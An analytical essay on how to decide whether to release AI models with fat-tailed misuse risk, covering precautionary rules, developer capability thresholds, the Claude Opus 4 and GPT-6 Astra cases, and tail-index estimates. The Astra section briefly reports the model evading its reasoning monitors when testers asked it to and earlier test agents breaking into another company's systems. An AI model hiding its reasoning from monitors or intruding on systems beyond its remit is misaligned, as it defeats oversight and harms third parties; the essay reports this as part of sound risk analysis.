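The rules all depend on which models the analyst includes. Under maxmin, one model with an expected cost above $10 billion is enough to block the illustrative release, so the decision depends on whether the analyst includes that model. Heal and Millner (2015) observe that climate science, which they regard as the best-understood part of the climate problem, offers too few chances to verify models for that choice to be entirely objective. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give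 the smooth model a new foundation and study the special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. Developers cannot wait for such data on misuse events that happen once in a thousand years.

Ambiguity aversion can also make people inconsistent over time. Suppose a woman who follows maxmin has bet on black or yellow in Ellsberg's urn, and learns before the payout that the ball is not yellow. She updates every distribution in her set. The probability of red is now at least one in three, while the probability of black could still be zero, so she wants to switch to red or yellow. Yet both bets pay if the ball is yellow, so her original choice could only have mattered if the ball was not yellow, which is what she has now learned.

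If she foresees the switch, she will also pay up to $33 not to hear the news, because her original bet is worth $67 on the worst distribution and the one she would switch to is worth $33. A developer who followed maxmin could have the same reason to avoid a free safety test, which is a serious defect in a rule meant to promote caution. Theorists have a partial fix for maxmin, but it requires the structure and timing of the information to be fixed in advance, which is impossible for discoveries about an AI model's capabilities.

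The benefits may be ambiguous too. Suppose the release might bring $20 billion a year instead of $10 billion, and nobody can say which is more likely. The largest regret from withholding is then $19.98 billion, which exceeds the $18.3 billion from releasing, so minimax regret now favours release. Maxmin still favours withholding because it counts only the lower benefit, but this assumes that withholding leaves the world in a known and safe state. If the model might also help defenders against some existing danger, withholding has a bad worst case too, and maxmin could favour either option. Millner and colleagues' theoretical result has the same implication, since extra caution about unknown odds favours a precaution only if the precaution makes the outcome depend less on those odds.

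### Harms nobody has yet imagined

Experts can disagree about the probability of an attack only after someone has thought of it. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) extends the theory of ambiguity aversion to people who worry that every model they have may be wrong. That worry may make a developer more cautious, but it doesn't show what the models have missed.

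Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to look for the missing harms. They describe accumulated gains and losses by time t as

X(t) = bt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

The first term is a steady trend and the second is small random fluctuation. N is the number of catastrophes so far, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If there are an average of r catastrophes a year, with an average loss of ξ each, the expected yearly loss from them is r × ξ. The harm side of the illustrative release is the same kind of product.

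Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into three classes: those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that "God alone knows". People may imagine an unknown danger and later observe it, but the model assumes that they never forget one, so events move only towards the first class. An analyst who relies on the historical record sees only the first class. The aim is to move dangers from the third class into the second before they occur.

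An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, with named actors, a sequence of events and at least one point where a different action would have prevented it. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely the story is and what it would cost. The agency combines their figures with estimates for real catastrophes, publishes the result and starts on another story. The US Treasury already does something like this for terrorism. In one request, it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta.

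Carpenter and colleagues compare this process with an analyst who doesn't speculate and notices each imaginable danger only with probability p. That analyst underestimates the expected loss by (1 − p) × r × ξ for each danger. In another invented example, underwriters assess five scenarios, each with a 0.1% yearly chance and a $20 billion average loss, for a combined expected loss of $100 million a year. If p is 20%, the analyst who doesn't speculate counts $20 million of this on average and misses $80 million. That analyst also underestimates the variance, so the future looks safer and more predictable than it should. The advantage of speculating is greatest in the early rounds and shrinks if the other analyst gradually becomes more imaginative. Another round is worthwhile as long as it costs less than the value it adds through better estimates, ideas for prevention and future options.

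The first result is nearly true by definition, because it measures the analyst's error against the speculators' own estimate rather than the truth. If the underwriters greatly exaggerate a danger, the analyst who never thought of it may be closer to the truth. For this reason, Carpenter and colleagues want different people to write the stories and to assign their probabilities, so that an underwriter with no stake in a frightening story can give it a probability close to zero.

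The more serious limitation for fat tails is that the model assumes a finite average loss, and its proofs use moment-generating functions, which don't exist for an uncapped power law. The formulas therefore don't cover the case that worried Weitzman unless the analyst first caps the loss. Carpenter and colleagues also assume that catastrophes arrive independently, although they accept that real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new method. Attackers might also learn from the published stories, and writing more stories need not exhaust the third class.

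The process supplies probabilities and losses but no rule for acting on them. Carpenter and colleagues assume a risk-neutral policymaker and don't model the benefits of AI. They warn that a horrific imagined outcome should not by itself justify the most restrictive response, but under maxmin it could come close to doing so. If one underwriter put the expected cost of a new scenario above $10 billion a year, and the agency included that estimate in its set, the illustrative release would fail no matter how many other underwriters thought the scenario absurd.

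## Precautionary rules and capability thresholds

The methods discussed so far all need an estimate of expected cost, even if it comes from the most pessimistic expert. A precautionary rule doesn't need one, because it prescribes a response to a specified kind of harm once that harm is possible, however unlikely. Large AI developers now apply roughly this kind of rule to their own models, although the wording of their rules tends to reintroduce cost-benefit analysis.

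### Four rules in place of the sum

The best-known strong precautionary principle is the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in Wisconsin in 1998. It calls for precautions when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science hasn't fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Defenders point to asbestos and leaded petrol, which companies sold for decades while they could still call the evidence incomplete. The Rio Declaration of 1992 is weaker. It rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

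The strong precautionary principle forbids the illustrative release until the developer shows it is safe, regardless of the tail index or the size of the benefits. The developer could almost never show this, because even decades without a disaster would prove little about an event this rare.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar and long-standing critic of the strong principle, would keep a version of it for catastrophes. His catastrophic harm precautionary principle applies when the worst case is catastrophic and regulators can't reliably estimate its probability. It then makes sense to take special measures against the worst case, but regulators should prefer the cheapest measures that work and check what new risks they create. The mildest version Sunstein describes is a reminder to count an unlikely catastrophe at its full size, including the social disruption that follows the first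 deaths. A stronger version adds a margin of safety, like an insurance premium. The strongest is maximin, which he reserves for cases where the probabilities are truly unknown and avoiding the worst case doesn't cost too much.

Withholding the illustrative release costs $10 billion a year, or 0.01% of the world's $100 trillion in consumption. A society could bear that cost, so Sunstein's principle would support withholding if no cheaper measure dealt with the danger. In practice, a regulator following the principle would first look for safeguards.

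Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read, Raphael Douady and colleagues proposed a narrower and much stricter rule in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). It applies only to ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, and only if the harm can spread through a whole system. If both conditions hold, they forbid the activity unless its proponents can show that it is safe, and they don't let benefits count against the risk. Their argument is about repetition. If each exposure carries a chance p of ruin, the chance of ruin after n independent exposures is

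1 − (1 − p)^n

which approaches certainty as n grows, however small p is. A gambler who keeps accepting a small chance of losing everything will eventually lose everything, and the average return on the bets up to that point is irrelevant.

Suppose again that more than a billion deaths would count as ruin. With an uncapped tail index of 0.5, the illustrative release adds a one-in-a-million chance of ruin each year. A thousand such releases would together add a 0.1% chance each year, which accumulates to 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Taleb and colleagues would therefore forbid the release if the model could help someone start a pandemic. They would not apply the rule to a model that could at worst help criminals rob banks, because those losses stay local. They drew the same line in favoring a ban on genetically modified crops but not on small-scale nuclear power.

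The argument, like the objection to fixed probability cutoffs, is a good reason to judge releases as a group. It is a weaker reason for a ban, because ruin becomes certain only if the danger never fades. If the combined risk started at 0.1% a year and halved every decade as defences improved, the chance that it ever caused ruin would be about 1.5%. Most people would still find that far too high, but it can be compared with other risks and benefits.

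Graciela Chichilnisky, whose theorem Millner used as a reason to leave out very unlikely events, regards expected utility's insensitivity to such events as a defect. She requires a criterion to respond to both frequent and rare events, and shows that it then has two parts, one of them ordinary expected utility and the other reserved for catastrophes. A simplified version, with money in place of utility, scores each option as

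(1 − w) × (expected net benefit) + w × (outcome in the worst case)

where w is the weight on catastrophe. If the mild model of harm is right, the expected net benefit of the illustrative release is $9.98 billion. The worst case is the death of everyone alive, a loss of $80,000 trillion. The release then fails if w is greater than one in 8 million. That is also the probability of extinction at which the ordinary sum would reject it, so in this version the weight does the work of an extra probability of disaster. No evidence could establish its size.

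The result also depends on what happens if the developer withholds the model. If someone could cause human extinction with existing tools, releasing and withholding the model have the same worst case, so the second term cancels and the release passes. An analyst can avoid this only by restricting the second term to catastrophes that the release causes.

| Rule | What triggers it | What it requires | Illustrative release |
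|---|---|---|---|
| Strong precautionary principle | Any threat to health or the environment | Precaution until the proposer shows safety | Withhold |
| Sunstein's principle | A catastrophic worst case of unknown probability | The cheapest measures that work, if the cost is bearable | Add safeguards, or withhold if none work |
| Taleb and colleagues' rule | Possible ruin that spreads through a whole system | A ban unless proponents show safety | Withhold if the model could help start a pandemic |
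| Chichilnisky's criterion | Always applies | Separate weight for catastrophe | Withhold if w exceeds one in 8 million and only release risks extinction |

In *The costs and benefits of benefit-cost analysis*, Chichilnisky also distrusts the prices used in such analysis. She points out that if all the water in the United States dried up, standard methods might register a fall of only 2% in national income, because they count the water that crops need but generally not the water that people need. As an interim measure, she advises reporting physical quantities when the prices are suspect. For the illustrative release, this would mean reporting 2 expected deaths a year under the mild model and about 2,800 under the severe one. This is sensible advice and avoids the debatable figure of $10 million per life, but a regulator would still have to decide how many deaths the benefits are worth.

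### When withholding is dangerous too

Sunstein's main objection to the strong principle is that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Allowing genetically modified crops might cause an ecological disaster, and banning them might leave people hungry, so the principle forbids both. It seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. The principle likewise forbids releasing a powerful AI model because the model may help an attacker design a pathogen, and forbids withholding it because it may help a laboratory design the vaccine.

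The usual first reply is that whoever wants to change things bears the burden of proof. This breaks the tie only by assuming that the present situation is safe, which is in dispute if defenders need the model.

Taleb and colleagues have a better reply. Their rule covers so few activities that it seldom forbids both options. Going without a new crop or a new coding assistant costs money and may lead to deaths, but it doesn't end civilisation. This seems right for most of the benefits of the illustrative release. The reply fails if the model would help to prevent a pandemic, because withholding it then also leaves some chance of ruin. In another invented variant, release adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of ruin and removes an existing chance of two in a million. Anyone who cares only about avoiding ruin should then release the model, but they can't know this without estimating and comparing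 tail probabilities, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel requires consistency, which means that no version of the principle may recommend a precaution that the same version would also forbid. If demanding only "some possibility of catastrophe" rules out both releasing and withholding, the analyst should demand more evidence until only one option is forbidden. In the vaccine case, the analyst might require a demonstrated mechanism of harm instead of a conceivable one. This avoids the contradiction but makes the verdict depend on which danger has the better evidence, and the better-studied danger may not be the larger one.

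### Brooks's case against precaution for open models

In the AI Frontiers guest commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Ben Brooks argues against precaution by pointing to the benefits of open models. He describes a tacit agreement among US companies to keep the best models closed and publish the weights of those that trail them. He expects this to leave everyone renting essential technology from a few firms, which he calls digital feudalism. Users can't inspect a closed model for hidden faults, adapt it fully to their own work or be sure that their data stays private.

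Brooks thinks precautionary laws also burden open models most, because a developer that has published its weights can't meet licensing and liability rules by monitoring and blocking users. He would therefore permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if the risk is unacceptable and can't be dealt with by a less burdensome measure. He would still accept requiring developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document why they decided to publish.

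Part of Brooks's case relied on evidence that is now out of date. In August 2025, he wrote that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. A year later, in OpenAI's tests, a new model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. That model is closed, so the finding doesn't show that any open model is dangerous, but it undermines a general presumption that frontier models are harmless.

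The deeper disagreement is about what to do with weak evidence. Brooks treats risk as the product of probability, consequence and confidence in the estimates, so low confidence makes a risk smaller. For Weitzman, low confidence fattens the tail and makes the risk larger. In the illustrative release, whether Brooks's rule is defensible depends on what "confidence" means. The rule is defensible if confidence means the 10% weight on the severe model, because multiplying that model's $28.3 billion by 10% gives $2.83 billion, almost exactly the ordinary average of $2.85 billion. It is mistaken if an analyst calculates that average and then cuts it to $285 million because the experts are unsure, since this counts the same doubt twice.

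His stronger point is that unfounded restrictions also do harm, and that the burden of proof should shift to regulators, who would have to show evidence for any restriction.

### What advisers owe the people they advise

Decision-makers can weigh a catastrophic risk only if their advisers mention it, whoever bears the burden of proof. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, argues that economists who ignore or play down fat-tailed risks probably breach a professional duty. Scientists who advise governments have to state their uncertainty honestly and manage inductive risk, the risk of being wrong in one direction or another. An economist who leaves catastrophe out of a model has in effect decided that wrongly ignoring it would be an acceptable mistake.

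Leaving out extreme losses can change the estimate a great deal. Frank compares two uses of the same climate-economy model, PAGE. A US government working group estimated the average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $43 in a scenario where concentrations stabilise. The economist Simon Dietz allowed catastrophic losses of up to 99% of consumption and estimated averages of $224 to $378 for a similar scenario. Dietz also used lower discount rates, so the tail explains only part of the difference.

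Frank does not claim that reporting the tail settles what to do. Weitzman described his theorem as a very strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle", but he still needed to put a value on civilisation to get a finite answer. Frank regards setting that value as an ethical problem with no agreed solution. The duty to report is more modest than any of the four rules, so it is easier to defend. Brooks could accept it without conceding anything, since telling a regulator about a poorly understood risk doesn't commit the regulator to a ban. In the illustrative release, an adviser would meet the duty by presenting both models and the 10% weight, because the average of $2.85 billion alone would hide the fact that makes the decision hard.

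### The thresholds that developers use

A developer can test whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous task, though not whether releasing it will end civilisation. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises to add safeguards. The three leading US developers each publish a framework of such thresholds. The current texts are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company plans to revise; and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April.

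| Developer | Misuse threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Filters on conversations, vetting for exempt users, rewards for finding weaknesses, protection against theft of the weights |
| Anthropic | Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, with effects like those of Covid-19 or worse | At least the same protections for a wider range of uses, plus advice to governments on early detection |
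| OpenAI | "High" ability, such as meaningful help for novices with known biological threats | No deployment until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI | "Critical" ability, such as attacking many well-defended computer systems without human help | The same standard, and safeguards during development too |
| Google | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale | A written safety case, internal approval before outside release, stronger security for the weights |
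| Google | Help with high-impact cyberattacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale | The same |

Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Google has one, but recommends only moderate security for the weights of models that reach it. It argues that automated defences could adapt if a model leaked and that tighter security would slow innovation.

All of these thresholds leave room for judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the company's standard for "High" models very vague and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. Google may count a release as acceptable partly because rival models are just as capable and less well protected. It may also relax its security requirement if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

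State laws base their thresholds on the size of the harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act originally set the figure at 100 people and barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The legislature and governor later agreed on amendments that aligned the definition with California's and dropped the ban. Both laws require large developers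 to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither specifies when developers must withhold a model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, sorts risks into tiers. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it uses the same figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. OpenAI's own safety framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and declines to tie the word to any statute. The smallest event in the illustrative release, with 1,000 deaths, is twenty times California's threshold for a catastrophe but may not meet Anthropic's definition.

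### Claude Opus 4 and a threshold nobody could rule out

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), then in force, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy sorted those measures into AI Safety Levels, and all earlier models had been at level 2. Level 3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

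Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for every previous model. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the internet alone and others with Opus 4 as well. Graders gave the internet-only group an average of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, about 2.5 times as high. The groups were small, and someone with a good plan would still be far from having a working weapon. Anthropic judged the result close enough to its threshold to apply the level 3 standards as a precaution while it continued studying whether the model needed them.

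Anthropic had described its planned safeguards in October 2024, in a version log it still maintains (Anthropic, 2026). Filters check requests and answers in real time, a slower system reviews conversations afterwards, and staff respond quickly when someone finds a way around the filters. Vetted users with a legitimate need can get exemptions. The level 3 security standard also protects the weights against theft, but eight days before the release Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision, but it shows that a developer can promise to meet a standard and then change it shortly before it applies.

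Anthropic's decision followed the logic of a precautionary rule, since the company treated uncertainty as a reason to act and bore the burden of showing that the model was safe. But following the rule required fairly little. Anthropic didn't have to withhold the model, and most customers would never notice a filter for weapons questions.

The illustrative release shows why such a middle option is attractive. Suppose, again with invented figures, that safeguards would reduce the $10 billion in benefits by $1 billion and prevent nine in ten of the added misuse events. If the mild model is right, the safeguards reduce the net benefit by almost $1 billion a year. If the severe model is right, they turn a loss of $18.3 billion into a gain of about $6.2 billion. They are worthwhile if the severe model has a weight above about 4%, and with them the release has a positive net benefit under both models.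 An analyst who averages the models with a 10% weight on the severe one would choose the safeguards, and so would someone who follows maxmin. Taleb and colleagues would still object, because a tenth of the chance of ruin remains.

Filters of this kind don't protect downloaded copies of a model, and people who download a copy can often train away its refusals too. If the developer of an open-weight model can't rule out a dangerous ability, it has fewer choices than Anthropic had. Its main options are to publish the model, withhold it, or try to remove the ability before publishing.

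As models improve, it gets harder to rule out that they have crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

### Safeguards for models rated Critical

OpenAI reached the same point with a higher threshold in August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical for cyber risk if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a stated goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that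 didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

This time, precaution delayed training and used extra computing power. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, partly because agents in an earlier cyber test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

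OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards for Astra. It trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests, and on a test set of attempts to trick it, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Refusals alone wouldn't stop a persistent attacker, because if every attempt were independent, ten tries would succeed at least once 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also uses separate classifiers to look for abuse, and applies broader refusals to accounts that seem risky. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities, with access for more defenders to follow. Inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra runs in stricter isolation, saved copies are encrypted, and a model has to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it.

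OpenAI also monitors the model itself whenever it uses tools, and can stop unauthorised actions. The company acknowledges that this layer has weakened in one respect, because Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals and sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published later, in November, describes the same general approach of alignment, isolation, blocking and monitoring.

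Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges these safeguards will also block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities. Sunstein's objection therefore applies even to partial precautions, because every request the filters wrongly refuse may leave a vulnerability unfixed.

Even the highest rating only delayed Astra's release. OpenAI released it 27 days after first saying that it couldn't exclude a Critical rating. The company judged that it had "sufficiently" reduced the risk of severe harm, but its framework doesn't quantify "sufficiently".

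### The sum inside the threshold

Any threshold at which a developer stops implies a view about costs and benefits. Suppose a developer would give up the $10 billion of benefits from the illustrative release if it raised the yearly chance of a disaster by a certain amount. With each life valued at $10 million, that amount implies how many people the developer must think an average disaster would kill.

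| Added yearly chance at which the developer withholds | Average death toll at which this breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million |
| 0.01% | 10 million |
| 1 in 8 million | 8 billion |

If a developer's decisions are consistent, they imply an average death toll, even if the developer has never thought about it. A fixed threshold also ignores how useful each model is. If a release were worth only $100 million a year, withholding it because of an added 0.1% chance of catastrophe would break even at an average of 10,000 deaths instead of a million.

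Google's thresholds explicitly refer to additional expected harm, so applying them requires an expected-value calculation. If harm had a tail index of 1 or below and no upper limit, its expected value would be infinite, and any model that helped an attacker even slightly would exceed the threshold. Google obviously doesn't intend this, so its assessors must be assuming either a thinner tail or some limit on the damage. The framework doesn't specify which.

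Thresholds based on the number of deaths can even rank releases in the wrong order. Suppose the power laws in the illustrative release continue down to events with 50 deaths, roughly California's threshold. The release then adds about 0.4 such events a year if the index is 2, and about 0.0045 if it is 0.5. By that count, the thin-tailed release looks about ninety times as dangerous, but its expected harm is $400 million a year, against $28 billion for the fat-tailed release with a cap of 8 billion deaths. A 50-death threshold is a reasonable trigger for reporting incidents, which is California's main use of it, but it would be a poor test of which models to withhold.

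The best argument for thresholds is that they improve developers' incentives. A developer with a finished model and impatient customers can almost always find an estimate of the tail index that favours release. If it has to commit to a threshold before it knows what the model will earn, it has less reason to cheat, and outsiders can check a test of dangerous abilities more easily than a guess about the worst case. Thresholds protect against this only while the developer keeps its commitment. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The 2026 rewrite separates what the company will do alone from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped by itself, it would leave AI development to careless ones.

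In exchange, Anthropic now has to explain in regular risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals would impose much the same risk anyway, its board and an independent trust must approve the report. Critics can therefore see and challenge the cost-benefit calculation again. But neither Anthropic's framework nor Google's requires an estimate of how fat the tail is, although the cost-benefit result for the illustrative release depends on it.

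## How fat the tail of misuse harm is

Researchers have no record of catastrophic AI misuse from which to estimate a tail index, so they have to borrow one from other kinds of harm. The closest records cover deaths in terrorist attacks, deaths in epidemics and losses from cyber incidents. The best-known estimates are about 1.4 for terrorist attacks and between 0.6 and 0.75 for epidemics and cyber incidents. If the worst misuse event could kill everyone alive, the illustrative release fails below an index of about 0.59. The choice of record therefore matters a lot, and so can fairly small errors in the estimate from a single record.

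### Estimating a tail index

The simplest way to estimate the fatness of the tail is to plot the share of events that exceed each size against size, with logarithmic scales on both axes. A power law appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the tail index. But a small sample from a thin-tailed distribution can also look roughly straight, as Clauset, Young and Gleditsch note in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), so a straight line doesn't prove that the data follow a power law.

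The Hill estimator replaces the graph with a formula. If X₁ to X_k are the k largest events in descending order, then

1/α = (1/k) × Σ ln(Xᵢ / X_k)

The analyst divides each large event by the smallest of them, takes the logarithms and averages them. The index is one divided by that average. If the four largest attacks on record had killed 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 people, the index would be 0.96. If the largest had killed 80,000 instead, the index would be 0.62, so a single event can change the result greatly.

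A third method comes from extreme-value theory. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. The chance of exceeding the threshold by more than z is

(1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is positive, the tail index is 1/ξ. The attraction is that the analyst needn't know the shape of the rest of the distribution. But a straightforward fit assumes that the sizes of the large events are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, as Ross and Markwick explain in *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026). Real extremes often come in clusters, and their typical size changes over time. Ross and Markwick's own model allows for both, and it predicted new extremes better than simpler versions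 did across four real data sets.

Even when the assumptions hold, a few dozen events leave wide error bands. The standard error of the Hill estimate is roughly α/√k, so with 25 events and a true index of 1, the estimate could easily fall between 0.6 and 1.4. Narrowing that range to between 0.9 and 1.1 would take nearly 400 events. Lowering the threshold always adds events, but the extra ones may not belong to the tail.

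### Deaths in terrorist attacks

Terrorism has the best data. Clauset and colleagues used a database that records 9,101 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2006, and fitted a power law to the 547 that killed at least 12 people. They report a density exponent of 2.38, which makes the tail index 1.38, with a standard error of 0.06. The index is about six standard errors above 1, so the fitted distribution has a finite mean.

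The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed several times as many people as any other in the data. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tested whether it was an outlier. They removed it, repeatedly resampled the remaining attacks, refitted the tail each time and calculated the chance of at least one attack as large over four decades. They estimated that chance at between 11% and 35%, so the attack was not especially surprising. They also found that a lognormal distribution, which had been rejected in the 2007 article, fitted the tail about as well as a power law. Both distributions have a finite mean here, so the choice between them matters mainly when extrapolating to attacks much larger than any on record.

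The average over all weapons may be the wrong figure for AI misuse, however. Clauset and colleagues sorted attacks by weapon, counting the injured as well as the dead, and got an index of 1.37 for firearms, 1.52 for explosives, 0.9 for fire and 0.5 for chemical and biological weapons. The severe model of the illustrative release also uses an index of 0.5, but this estimate is weak support for it. The estimate comes from 19 attacks, and one of them, the sarin attack on the Tokyo underground, accounts for 96% of the casualties. Clauset and colleagues add that the recorded count for that attack, about 5,000, is too high.

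Still, an average across weapons can mislead. Chemical and biological attacks made up only 0.2% of the attacks that hurt anyone, but if the fitted curves held far beyond the data, they would outnumber all other attacks with more than about 9,000 casualties. Nineteen events are too few to establish that the curves hold that far.

*Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) derives the power law for deaths from a model in which fighters form groups that merge and break apart. If the power law does come from how people organise, the historical index may not apply to AI-assisted attacks, because a large part of the worry about AI is that one person could do what used to take an organisation.

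### Deaths in epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths each, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the 25 deadliest, those with roughly 200,000 deaths or more, and estimated ξ at 1.62, a tail index of 0.62. The standard error of 0.52 implies a 95% range for the index from about 0.4 to 1.7. They concede that more data could lead to an estimate with a finite mean, but they think the index is below 1 based on the other evidence.

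They also randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%, and in a separate test dropped up to seven epidemics at a time. The index stayed below 1 in both tests. This makes the unreliability of many old chronicles less of a concern, but it doesn't address the bigger doubt about whether the largest epidemics follow a power law at all.

The index changes with the choice of threshold, which is a good reason for that doubt. The Hill formula gives an index of 0.40 for the 25 deadliest epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list, 0.62 for the 18 with at least a million deaths, 0.75 for the eight deadliest and 1.03 for the top five. A true power law would give the same index each time, apart from sampling error.

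Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found the same drift and pointed out that a lognormal distribution would produce it. He fitted a lognormal to all 72 epidemics, and data simulated from it reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. The power law described the data as well as the lognormal only for the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths.

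A lognormal always has a finite mean, but with Corral's parameters that mean is about 25 million deaths, five times the recorded average. More than half of it comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive, so an analyst who prefers the lognormal still has to decide where to cap it.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, avoided the cap by measuring each epidemic's intensity, which is its deaths divided by the world population and by its duration in years. A short epidemic can in principle have any intensity, so they could fit the distribution without assuming where its tail ends. Their data cover 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They left out later ones because vaccines and treatments had begun to change how epidemics end.

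The estimated index is 0.71, with a 95% range of roughly 0.56 to 0.98 by the usual formula. This is a stronger result than Cirillo and Taleb's because the fit uses about 150 epidemics, six times as many as theirs, and the estimate hardly changed when Marani and colleagues varied the threshold fortyfold. But it describes yearly death rates, so it can't be used directly in a calculation that counts deaths, and it describes a world with hardly any modern medicine.

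Marani and colleagues also found that the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, while the distribution of their intensity stayed much the same. By their estimate, the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza has fallen from 1.1% then to 0.25% today. So a change in how often disasters happen needn't change the tail index, and the number of outbreaks is a poor guide to how severe the worst one will be.

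### Losses from cyber incidents

Measured by financial losses, cyber incidents look about as fat-tailed as epidemics. The review *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 from two earlier studies of cyber losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found Hill estimates below 1 for losses between 2008 and 2020, largely regardless of business sector, and warned that this could make cyber risk uninsurable.

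The newest estimate comes from insurance claims. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, wanted to study events that hit many organisations at once, but only four of those from 2020 to 2024 cost around $1 billion or more. So they used a language model to search claims for smaller events with at least two victims, and found more than 150. Claims don't reveal the full economic loss, so they measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from that year. The density exponent was 1.74, which gives a tail index of 0.74 and means that events at least ten times as large are about 5.5 times as rare.

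Henderson and colleagues then extrapolated beyond the largest event in their data, the breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit, whose cost they generously put at $2 billion. They expect an event a hundred times larger, costing $200 billion, about once every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. They conclude that cyber risk is insurable, since five natural disasters in the past two decades cost more than $100 billion each.

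That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own index. Dividing each loss by the expected number of years between such events gives about $0.7 billion a year for events ten times the size of MOVEit, $1 billion for a hundred times and $2.2 billion for a thousand times. Rarer, larger events therefore add more to the expected loss, and the extrapolation gives no reason to stop at a hundred times MOVEit. Henderson and colleagues have some evidence for a thinner tail, since a power law with a cutoff fitted slightly better than a pure one, but the difference wasn't significant.

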